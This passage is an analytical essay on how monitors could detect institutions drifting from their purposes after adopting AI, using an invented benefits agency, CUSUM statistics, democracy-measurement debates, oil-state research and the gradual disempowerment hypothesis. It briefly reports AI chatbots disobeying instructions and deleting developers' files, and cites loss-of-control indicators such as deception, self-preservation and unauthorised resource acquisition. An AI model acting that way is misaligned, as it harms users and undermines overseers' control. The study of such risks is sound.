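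Its method still depends on someone recognising that something went wrong. As Eastern Eye (2026) notes, software developers posted most of the cases recorded this year, and each had to notice the behaviour, consider it significant and report it publicly. Developers have good reason to do this when their files disappear, but a caseworker whose office has new categories for recording work sees no AI system disobeying anyone.

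Bollinger and colleagues describe a related problem, in which human oversight weakens as AI agents prove useful. They argue that detecting this would require monitoring how people respond to an agent, whereas incident reports usually focus on what the agent does.

### Can pooled reports reveal a trend?

A collection of incidents can show something that no single report does. For example, Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), adjusting for media attention and for how widely the software was available. Their method dated a lasting rise in risk to March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. The result held when they varied their assumptions. However, they were looking back with data up to September 2025, and spotting the change in 2022 would have been harder. They also had to estimate the software's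 availability from how many people had bookmarked eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Without that kind of adjustment, a rising number of reports can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that the proportion that were harmful fell from 60 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, even though matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. Harmful conversations increased from 2.4 million to 4 million, but all such conversations increased from 4 million to 12 million. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to other companies' chatbots, but they show that reported incidents can rise while the proportion of conversations that are harmful falls.

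The same problem would affect the benefits agency. If complaints about refusals doubled, a monitor could not conclude that the agency had become harsher without knowing how many claims it had decided.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods can work even with poor data, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. This is true of the hospital figures. If staff always report 14 percent of harmful events, 1,000 events produce 140 reports and 1,500 produce 210, so the rise is visible even though most events go unreported.

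But the bias may change during a goal shift. Suppose staff gradually come to see some of the harm as normal, and their reporting rate falls from 14 percent to a little over 9 percent. Then 1,500 events also produce 140 reports, so the system shows no change even though harm has risen by half. Reports from people outside the institution, such as claimants or their lawyers, would be less affected, though claimants can also get used to poor treatment.

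Sometimes a slow trend enters a database only after someone else has measured it. The OECD's monitor recorded the Observatory's findings from its first months, which covered nearly 700 cases, as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). It later did the same with a rise in July, in *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). These entries are useful to someone reading about the subject, but anyone counting entries to find out whether AI was misbehaving more often would have seen only two.

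The July figures also show why a monitor needs a rule for separating trends from noise. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents that month, almost double the number in June. The Observatory had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March. If it used the same method throughout, the monthly number must have dropped sharply in the spring before rising again, so a jump from one month to the next is weak evidence of a trend by itself.

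### Adding up small changes

Statisticians who monitor factories have long had to detect slow changes in noisy figures, and their methods can show how much a monitor misses by looking only for unusual events. In the invented benefits agency, caseworkers initially spend 40 percent of their time helping claimants, and this share falls by an average of two percentage points a quarter. Suppose the quarterly changes vary at random, with a standard deviation of two points, so the share sometimes falls by four points and sometimes doesn't fall at all.

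One possible rule is to investigate any change of more than three standard deviations, or six points, in a single quarter. Like incident-based monitoring, this rule judges each change separately. If the share falls by an average of two points a quarter, the chance of a fall of more than six points in any one quarter is only about 2.3 percent. The rule would therefore take about 44 quarters on average to trigger an investigation, while the share would reach zero in 20. There is roughly a 63 percent chance that caseworkers would stop helping claimants altogether before an investigation began.

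A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the changes instead. To look for a decline, let *x*(*t*) be the number of points by which the share fell in quarter *t*, with a rise counting as negative. The monitor calculates

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*),

where *S* starts at zero and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. A second sum looks for increases in the same way. If either reaches a set limit, the monitor investigates.

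Suppose *k* is one point, the limit is ten, and the share falls by 3, 0, 4, 1 and 2 points over five quarters. None of these changes would trigger the first rule, but the sum goes from 2 to 1, then to 4, 4 and 5, which is halfway to an alarm. When the share has no underlying trend, rises and falls tend to cancel out, and subtracting *k* each quarter pulls the sum back towards zero. When the share falls by an average of two points a quarter, the sum grows by an average of one.

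| | Flag any change over six points | Cumulative sum with a limit of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to detect a fall of two points a quarter | 44 quarters | 10 quarters |
| Average time to a false alarm when nothing is changing | 370 quarters | 465 quarters |

The cumulative sum therefore detects the change over four times as fast in this case, and it raises fewer false alarms. These figures assume that each quarter's random variation is normally distributed and doesn't depend on the quarter before. They also assume that the monitor knows how much the share usually varies, which would require some years of earlier records.

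Ten quarters is still a long time. By then the share would have fallen from 40 to about 20 percent, and the agency would have lost many of its experienced caseworkers. Lowering the limit to eight would shorten the average time to an alarm to a little over eight quarters, but there would be a false alarm every 168 quarters, or 42 years, on average. For one agency that seems worthwhile. A body that watched 100 similar agencies would get a false alarm about every five months, which it could probably manage if each took a few weeks to check.

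Slower changes are harder to catch. If the share fell by one point a quarter, the original cumulative sum would take about 38 quarters to raise an alarm, and the share would reach zero in 40. A smaller *k* could help detect slower changes, but the limit would then need to be higher to avoid too many false alarms.

Real figures may also not fit the assumptions. If the agency estimates the share from a sample of work records, an apparent recovery will often follow an unusually low quarter. Those errors partly cancel out, so the cumulative sum would raise fewer false alarms than the calculation suggests. A hiring freeze could cause more false alarms by reducing the share for several quarters in a row without any lasting change in the agency's aims.

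An alarm would show only that the share had fallen, not whether claimants were worse off. The method also works only if the agency records the right thing, because an agency that tracked closed cases would see its figures improve every quarter.

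## Which indicators could reveal the change?

Records of five things would probably reveal a change in an institution's goals better than incident reports do: where its money and staff time go, what it rewards staff for, whose appeals and objections change its decisions, how long it could run without its AI system, and how far its decisions depart from its stated purpose. This list is inferred from the cases and mechanisms described so far, and nobody has tested the five as a set. Each can mislead, because the figures can change when goals haven't, and managers who know which figures are monitored can make them look better.

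| What to watch | Data | Reading that suggests a goal shift | Innocent explanation | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff time | Budgets, contracts and their amendments, samples of work records | Spending or hours move steadily away from a purpose named in the law | Software does the work more cheaply, or fewer people need it | Record other work under the old heading |
| Rewards | Targets, appraisals, bonuses, lists of promotions | Managers reward what the software counts, and continue after learning of the harm | A temporary push to clear a backlog | Keep a balanced appraisal form but promote people for speed |
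| Appeals and objections | Appeals and complaints, their outcomes, and any later change in practice | Suppliers and people with lawyers get practices changed, while others don't | Lawyers choose stronger cases | Settle awkward appeals before a ruling, or make it harder to appeal |
| Running without AI | Drills with the system switched off, staffing and training records | The institution could keep going for less and less time | Ordinary dependence, like that on electricity | Announce drills in advance and use the best staff |
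| Stated purpose and decisions | The founding law, and a random sample of decisions that outsiders judge against it | More decisions depart from the law's purpose, mostly in one direction | Parliament or the courts changed what the law requires | Rewrite the stated purpose to fit the decisions |

### Reading the figures

Financial records are a good place to start because institutions already keep them. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for purchases concentrating among fewer suppliers, budgets that no longer match the stated strategy, and contract changes that gradually extend what an AI system does. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of spending and adding the results. An agency that spends equally on four suppliers scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one supplier's share grows to 70 percent and the others shrink to 10 percent each, the score rises to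 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. That would suggest the agency depends more on one supplier, though it may just have got a discount for buying in bulk.

Promotions can show an institution's priorities better than its official targets. Suppose an office promotes 20 of its 100 caseworkers in a year. If it ignored both speed and accuracy, it would promote about four of the 20 fastest caseworkers and about four of the 20 most accurate. If it instead promotes 15 of the fastest and four of the most accurate, it is rewarding speed, even if its appraisal form gives accuracy equal weight.

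The success rate of appeals can stay the same while fewer people win them. Suppose people appeal 100 of every 1,000 refusals and win 60 of those appeals. The agency then introduces a long appeal form, and people appeal only 40 and win 24. The success rate is still 60 percent, but 36 fewer people get their money. A monitor should therefore also track successful appeals per 1,000 refusals. That number may also fall because the agency has become better at deciding claims, so someone would need to check a random sample of refusals to find out why it fell.

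Another indicator is whether an institution changes its practice after losing a case. The department behind Robodebt, for example, kept its general practice after the 2017 tribunal ruling against it. A record of individual outcomes would have shown that the appeals system worked for the claimant who won, but not that the ruling made little difference to anyone else.

A simple formula can estimate how long an agency could run without its AI system. Let *a* be the number of claims that arrive each week, *n* the number of caseworkers, and *r* the number of claims that each can decide by hand in a week. If the agency can let *B* extra claims pile up before it breaks its legal deadlines, and claims arrive faster than staff can decide them, it can last

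*T* = *B* / (*a* − *nr*)

weeks. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive each week and the agency can absorb 20,000 extra. With 1,000 caseworkers who each decide ten, it can keep up indefinitely. With 750 caseworkers who are out of practice and decide only eight, it falls behind by 4,000 claims a week and lasts five weeks. If those 750 still decided ten each, it would last eight weeks. A drill that measures *r* can therefore help separate the effect of job cuts from that of lost skills.

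Dependence on AI is weak evidence that an institution's goals have changed. A hospital can't run for long without electricity, but the power company doesn't decide which patients it treats. Dependence is more useful as a warning that a supplier may be gaining influence.

Comparing an institution's decisions with its stated purpose comes closest to measuring a goal shift directly, but it also requires the most judgement. Outsiders could read a random sample of decisions alongside the founding law and plant test cases like those used to check reviewers. They would have to record the wording of the purpose at the start and keep using it, since institutions sometimes revise theirs, as OpenAI did in its tax filings.

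Even if all five indicators pointed the same way, they would show only that an institution's goals had changed and stayed changed. To find out whether AI was a cause, researchers would have to compare the institution with similar ones that hadn't adopted it. They would also need minutes, memos or interviews to learn whether anyone with authority had chosen the new goals.

### What have researchers proposed and collected?

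The best-known proposed indicators are for whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. It also suggests tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For states, it proposes measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and the extent of AI's involvement in policymaking, legal processes and security. It also proposes checking whether traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

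Most of these measures show how much AI does, not whose purposes it serves. An agency could let software make nearly all its decisions and still pay more of the people entitled to money than it did before. The fraction of decisions made mainly by AI would also be hard to count. At Cigna, for example, doctors signed denials in batches, so anyone counting would have had to decide whether the doctors or the software made them.

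Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems have no external reference point. An engineer can test a thermometer in melting ice because the ice's temperature is known, but no state is known to serve its citizens perfectly, so an index of how well states do this can't be tested in the same way. A single agency is somewhat easier to assess because it can be compared with its founding law and past record, though people may disagree about what the law requires. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. A fall in the hours caseworkers spend with claimants could be a sign of either.

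Bollinger and colleagues focus more on individual institutions. They rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as highly feasible to monitor but of only medium value for detection. They based these ratings on interviews and earlier research and did not test them, but the ratings seem about right. Outsiders can get many of these records through public databases, company filings or freedom of information requests, and some go back decades, well before modern AI. However, the records mostly show the effects of a change. Only people inside an institution can check whether an AI system's recommendations have moved away from what its leaders intended.

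The same paper suggests watching for executives who switch from calling their work "AI-assisted" to calling it "AI-driven", and for changes in safety staffing that show up in job advertisements. Job advertisements are probably the better guide, because a company can change its language without changing anything else.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have collected these series to look for goal shifts. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June that the main problem was too few people looking for AI-related turning points in existing records, not a lack of data. The same month, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) said long-term studies might detect disempowerment once researchers had defined it more clearly. In October, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gave human agency a value between 0 and 1, but only as conceptual shorthand.

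Numbers that look like measurements of institutional decline can come from research on other subjects. Sahoo assumes that institutions lose 8 percent of their human capacity each year. That figure comes from older research on organisational learning, including a finding that organisations lose 5 to 15 percent of their knowledge when they outsource work.

Other researchers have real data, but on something else. Sharma and colleagues studied how individuals use Claude. They argue that individual disempowerment could spread to the economy and culture if teams of people and AI outcompete everyone else while producing work that doesn't reflect human values. They didn't follow any institution to see whether this happens. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 list of seven indicators for loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, but these apply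 to the AI system, not the institution that uses it. Dedyaev's study of six American welfare systems comes closest to what is needed, but it relies on a history reconstructed from documents rather than regular measurements.

### Should a monitor trust counts or experts?

Political scientists have faced a similar problem in measuring democracy, which can also decline while its formal institutions remain. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks experts to rate specific features of each country. For example, they rate how free and fair an election was on a scale from 0 to 4. Five to ten experts usually answer each question. V-Dem's average democracy score fell modestly over the decade to 2021, as did that of Freedom House, which also relies on expert judgement.

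Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, checked whether facts that require little judgement showed the same decline. They used two international datasets on elections, parties and legislatures, along with records of constitutional limits on leaders and of attacks on journalists. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. In 234 cases between 2000 and 2018, a leader reached the end of a term and couldn't legally run again. Leaders made serious attempts to get around the limit in 60 of them, but these attempts didn't become more common. The number of journalists in prison rose, while murders of journalists fell after about 2008. An index that combined 12 indicators was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

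Little and Meng offer two explanations for the difference. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the counts miss, or news about democratic decline may have made experts more pessimistic. V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for individual experts who are unusually harsh or lenient, but it can't easily correct for all of them becoming harsher at once. In that case,

measured change = real change + change in shared bias.

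Little and Meng think that bias probably explains at least some of the gap.

V-Dem researchers replied that they could find little sign that growing pessimism among experts had lowered scores. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, point out that experts can revise their old scores when they add new ones, so those who had become gloomier might be expected to lower their earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4 percent changed any score in 2019 or later, and their changes weren't systematically more pessimistic. General pessimism should also have lowered scores fairly evenly across countries, but between 2012 and 2022, scores clearly fell in 32 countries, rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Indicators of censorship, free expression and the repression of civil society were among those that fell most often,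 while indicators of elections were the least likely to fall.

Knutsen and colleagues also argue that counts can be biased too. Many of Little and Meng's indicators are easy to score well on. The first five points on one seven-point scale of how competitive legislatures are describe countries where the opposition won no seats, so a democracy could get much worse before its score fell. The same fact can also mean different things. Rafael Correa removed term limits in Ecuador so he could seek a third term, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as part of centralising his authority. People can also adapt to a known test. Once researchers explain how suspicious digits in vote totals can reveal fraud, officials who cheat can choose their digits more carefully.

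A later experiment tested the pessimism theory more directly. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about that global trend before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), they rated their own country 0.31 on average, while the other experts averaged 0.35. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

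Marquardt and colleagues also asked experts to rate the trend in local restaurant quality. Those who had first been thinking about global democracy rated it at 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the others, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers take this as evidence that experts can keep general gloom out of their ratings of democracy, the subject they know best. But the plausible range for the effect on democracy ratings runs from −0.11 to 0.02, which includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants. The experiment also relied on one survey question to prompt gloom, which is a weak substitute for years of bad news.

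Little and Meng accept in their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that their counts capture only part of democracy. They still want to know why leaders who have weakened people's rights aren't staying in power longer. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) tried a compromise, using observable facts to predict expert scores. They found a decline, but it began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested.

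The V-Dem researchers have the stronger case on bias, but it isn't decisive. Experts' pessimism might most affect their answers to the vaguest questions, and questions about free expression leave more room for judgement than questions about vote-buying. The dispute is also narrower than it first appears, because electoral competition has stayed about the same worldwide and experts think that other freedoms have declined in a minority of countries.

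Anyone monitoring institutions should use both counts and expert judgment, and investigate when the two differ. Counts work best where the law sets a measurable requirement, such as a deadline for paying people. They can't reveal much if the requirement is too easy to meet. At the fictional benefits agency, an official signed every decision from 2027 to 2029, so the percentage of decisions signed would not have shown any change.

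Experts are more useful for judging whether the agency still helps people, and a monitor can check whether the experts' standards have changed. V-Dem now asks new experts to rate selected years going back to 1900, which gives them a longer frame of reference. An agency's monitor could go further and have people rate old and new files together without knowing the dates.

Suppose a panel reads case files from 2027 and rates the agency's help at 3.0 out of 4 on average. In 2029, a second panel rates new files at 2.2, an apparent fall of 0.8. It also rates the 2027 files, mixed in with the new ones, at 2.7. The second panel is therefore harsher by 0.3, and the real fall is 0.5. If the second panel had instead got used to less help, it might rate the new files at 2.9 and the old ones at 3.4. The apparent fall would be only 0.1, but comparing the second panel's two ratings would still show the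 real fall of 0.5. This method works less well if the agency's forms have changed so much that the panel can guess the files' dates.

Someone monitoring many institutions must also decide in advance how much each should count. Little and Meng's index was roughly stable in recent years when every country counted equally, but it fell from about 2018 when they weighted countries by population. The result depended heavily on India and China. Similarly, an average across 100 offices could hide a change at the one office that serves most claimants.

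Little and Meng also warn about co-optation, in which parties and legislatures can make an autocracy look more democratic while helping its ruler stay in control. An agency could likewise set up a claimants' panel, consult it every month and never change a decision as a result. Counting the decisions the panel changed would be more informative than counting its meetings.

Incident reports would still help explain a change that the other data had revealed. In a guide for policymakers, the research group Democratic Erosion (2024) recommends expert ratings and more objective data for tracking trends, and records of individual events for studying in detail how democratic decline and resistance to it happen.

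### What would move first at the benefits agency?

At the invented benefits agency, staff time would start to change first, but rewards would give the first clear signal. The first quarter's fall in the hours spent helping claimants is well within normal variation, and even the cumulative-sum rule would usually take more than two years to raise an alarm. The change in rewards is easier to detect because the director makes it in writing on a particular date in July 2027, when closed cases become the main target.

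The new target would be a good reason to have outsiders check a sample of refused applications straight away, even though it wouldn't prove that the agency's goals had changed. Checking then would give the agency about six months to correct the target before it lost its most experienced caseworkers.

The next clear signal would come in January 2028, when the agency cuts its caseworkers from 1,000 to 750. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, the agency could have run without the software indefinitely before the cuts, but for only about eight weeks afterwards, falling towards five as the remaining staff got out of practice. Later that year, the planning board's minutes would show that the supplier had a seat, and a contract amendment might show that the software now handled requests for home visits.

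The number of appeals would probably change late, and might not change much at all. People need time to appeal after a refusal, and someone who gives up halfway through an application has no decision to appeal. A panel comparing decisions with the founding law could find the change earlier, but only if its sample included abandoned applications as well as refusals.

Changes at other institutions might appear in a different order, or be hidden in an average. Chin and colleagues list several reasons an organisation can fail to sense a problem, including biased data, data that aren't detailed enough, and indicators that lag behind events. The data on UnitedHealthcare's refusals, for example, weren't detailed enough, because the overall rate that regulators collected hid the rise for nursing facilities. Breaking the figures down by type of care would have helped more than any improvement in statistical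 method.

### Who could collect the data?

Journalists, academics and charities could start with budgets, contracts, published targets and appeal statistics. They could also interview former staff and ask claimants what help they received. These sources would cover much of the first three groups of indicators, at least for public bodies. Private companies publish much less, so outsiders often learn how they reward staff only through a leak or a lawsuit.

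The other two groups require more access. Only the institution can switch off its system for a drill, and someone outside it should choose the date and the staff who take part. Reading a random sample of case files raises privacy problems, so the task would suit a public auditor or an ombudsman with a legal right to see the files. That right has to be enforceable, or an agency can refuse, as New York's labour department did.

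Whoever collects the data shouldn't depend on the institution for future work or set its targets. Publishing the five areas in advance but choosing the files, teams and dates at random could reduce gaming. The monitor would still have to repeat some measurements identically each year to tell a change in the institution from a change in the questions.

The outside audits that AI companies recently accepted are not meant to detect changes in what institutions pursue. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor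 model safety'* (Stan, 2026), which also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

The auditors' job, as publicly described, is to check the safety of the companies' models. An auditor could do that thoroughly without asking whether a company still pursues its stated mission, or how it rewards the staff who decide when to release a model. A board could ask those questions in its reviews, but it is part of the institution whose goals may have changed. The accord also applies only to the six companies that signed it, so it doesn't cover the agencies, insurers and ministries that use their products.

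The deal's enforcement is weak even for safety. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter requirements, but an audit is still worth little if the company can choose an auditor who asks easy questions.

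The safety audits could still provide a useful indicator of a company's goals if each auditor recorded how often its objections delayed or changed a release. If the auditor kept raising serious objections but they no longer delayed or changed releases, the company would probably be giving safety less weight than before. If objections became rarer, the models might have become safer, or the auditor might have become less willing to object. Another auditor would have to examine some of the same models to tell which.

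## Could such changes add up to a catastrophe?

An ombudsman can check one agency and an auditor can check one company, but some researchers worry about many institutions drifting at once. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Their hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, doesn't require AI systems that plot against people or a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

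### The argument step by step

The paper makes six claims, which boil down to five premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. Institutions then drift away from what people want.
4. Drift in one system, such as the economy, makes drift worse in others, such as politics and culture.
5. People eventually can't reverse the process.

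People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also simply because institutions need them. An army needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a treasury needs taxpayers with jobs. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no large society has ever been without it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the example of industrialisation, which destroyed traditional ways of life and raised the threat of socialist revolution. The advanced economies built welfare states to head that off.

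AI could reduce an institution's need for people by doing their work. *Position*, a conference version of the same paper, predicts that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. If machines could also police the streets, the state would have less to fear from its citizens. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI could help them do it more effectively.

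The drift could then spread. Companies that replace workers with AI could spend some of their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers. How much this matters depends on how strongly the systems affect one another. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, on some scale, and each loss causes a further loss elsewhere of *r* times its size. If *r* is below 1, the total loss is

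10 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 10 / (1 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.5, people lose 20 points, and with *r* at 0.8 they lose 50. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think *r* is above zero, but a runaway loss requires it to be at least 1, and they don't estimate it. The connections between systems can also help people, since voters who still have political power can use it to protect their incomes.

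The process might become irreversible if, as Sahoo argues, people who hand decisions to AI lose the skills they would need to challenge the results.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may still live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they lose resources outright and may struggle to meet their basic needs.

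In an invented example, people initially receive 60 of the economy's 100 units of income, and the rest goes to AI systems and the organisations that run them. Over 30 years, people's income grows by 2 percent a year, to about 109 units, while total income grows by 8 percent a year, to about 1,006. People's income is then 81 percent higher, but their share of the total has fallen from 60 to 11 percent.

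Now suppose that demand from AI companies pushes up the price of land and energy, so housing, food and heating cost 4 percent more each year. After 30 years these basics cost more than three times as much, and someone who spends everything on them can buy about 44 percent less than before. A relative loss can therefore become an absolute one when people have to bid against much richer buyers for necessities.

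### What a single institution can show

No known case clearly shows an institution's goals shifting, but a confirmed case would support the premise that institutions can drift away from what people want.

Even a confirmed case might reveal little about why institutions serve people. In the invented benefits agency, disabled claimants never had much leverage, because the agency didn't need their work or their taxes. It helped them because the law required it to. The agency did need its caseworkers, until software let it manage with fewer. This is a small example of AI reducing an institution's need for people, but those people were its staff, not the public.

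The agency's story also wouldn't show that drift spreads or becomes permanent. A parliament, newspaper or court independent of the agency could still force it to change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a way that many reasonable choices to delegate to AI could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions. But it says that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment.

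### Do states that need people less serve them less?

Oil has already made some states less dependent on their people. A government with large oil revenues can keep taxes low, buy support and pay its soldiers well. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Later writers summed it up as "no representation without taxation".

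In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding of many earlier studies that autocracies with more oil were less likely to become democratic. They worried that oil-rich countries might differ from others in lasting ways that also affect their politics, so they used data going back as far as 1800 to check whether each country became less democratic as its income from oil and other resources rose.

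Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, Haber and Menaldo found this pattern in only eight. In 19 countries, democracy and resource wealth moved in the same direction, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no sign that oil held democracy back in a statistical model of 163 countries from 1800 to 2006, which adjusted for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year.

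Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often. No country produced even $100 of oil per person a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

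Andersen and Ross then let the effect of oil in the 163-country model change after a turning point, testing every second year from 1976 to 1990. For each tested year from 1982 onwards, they found that oil significantly reduced democracy after that point.

They also objected to judging oil's effect only from countries that have a lot of it. Suppose oil states' democracy scores rise by 10 points while other countries' scores rise by 30. Someone who looked only at the oil states might conclude that oil had done no harm.

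Andersen and Ross are convincing about the timing, because the theory concerns money that governments receive, and few governments received much from oil before the 1970s. The size of the effect is less certain. In one version of their analysis, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 4.5 percent of the variation in democracy scores within the autocracies it affects, though they think their model understates oil's influence.

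*The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses geology to isolate the effects of oil, because geology affects how much oil a country has but shouldn't otherwise affect its politics. It finds that oil production impedes democracy and increases corruption but raises average income. That looks rather like relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but have less say.

Smith and Waldner are more sceptical, arguing that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They say the small states there distort the results through survivorship bias, in which a sample contains only the cases that lasted. When they correct for this, they no longer find a curse. In Latin America, oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s. Swenson and Schmoll, in *External Actors and the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that the curse exists,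 but substantial evidence that great oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

This evidence is more relevant to autocracies than to democracies. Andersen and Ross cite studies finding that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialise. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on the stronger claim that a democracy would stop serving its people once it no longer needed them, and research on oil gives little reason to believe that.

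But the comparison with oil may also understate the danger from AI. Even the richest oil state needs people to staff its ministries and its army. AI might eventually replace many of them, which would leave a government less dependent on its people than any that exists today. The nationalisations of the 1970s also suggest that it matters who receives the money. If oil affected politics only once governments controlled the profits, AI may change governments most when they can fund themselves from the income it produces.

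*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined what happens when oil income falls, using 36 countries whose production peaked and then declined for at least ten years. It compared each country's democracy scores, based on V-Dem's expert ratings, with the general trend among these oil producers. Fifteen years after the peak, scores were about nine percentage points higher relative to that trend. Government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests became more common, and elections became more competitive.

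This suggests that people can regain influence when a government needs them again, although these countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. But oil fields run dry, and there is no obvious reason AI would become less productive. A state that lived on income from AI might depend on its people again only if it chose to.

### Would well-aligned AI protect people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the argument is much less convincing if AI systems reliably do what their users want. Ministers, shareholders and voters could then ask an AI adviser whether a new arrangement would reduce their power. Most people with power want to keep it, so they would presumably act on a warning. The essay suggests that misaligned AI, or a few people using AI to take control, is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than gradual disempowerment. It also argues that handing decisions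 to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish, close-minded and incompetent.

AI could represent people as well as warn them. At the benefits agency, a claimant's own AI could fill in the form that would otherwise have made her give up, and appeal if the agency refused her. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests.

They can reply that institutions will have aligned AI too. Someone with a cheap assistant might face a company that spends a thousand times as much on a system working for the company. Alignment also doesn't determine which aims an AI system serves. The benefits agency's software could do everything the agency's managers asked and still help them move away from the agency's purpose.

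Competition could also be a problem. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that it would create a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned AI. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI make every decision and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other has people review the important decisions and grows by 8 percent. After 30 years, the more careful company makes up only 37 percent of their combined size, although it has grown to ten times its original size.

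The careful company has lost ground but survived. Its rival's owners may also still be in control, if the AI still works for them. The outcome would be worse if customers abandoned the careful company, or if the competitors were armies and the weaker one lost a war. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how much of a disadvantage human control creates, and whether those who keep it can survive.

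People may also fail to act on good advice. Climate scientists have warned governments for decades, yet emissions have been slow to fall, partly because each country bears the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefits with the rest of the world. Leaders might respond faster to a warning that they were about to lose their own power, which would give them some protection but wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else.

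### Voters, courts and slow organisations

If people don't like what institutions are doing, they can elect a different government or go to court. A court case helped end Robodebt, for example, though only after several years.

But legal power works only if others carry out the orders. Britain's king still formally approves every law and appoints the prime minister, but hardly anyone expects him to defy Parliament. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, he has kept *de jure* power without the *de facto* power to use it freely. Voters could end up in a similar position. Part of their *de facto* power comes from being able to strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight, and those threats matter less to a state that can manage without their labor, taxes or military service.

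The history of the monarchy is also somewhat reassuring, because people noticed when its kings lost power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and James II fled when his opponents turned to a rival. If AI-driven changes met similar resistance, people would have plenty of warning, although the struggle could be terrible.

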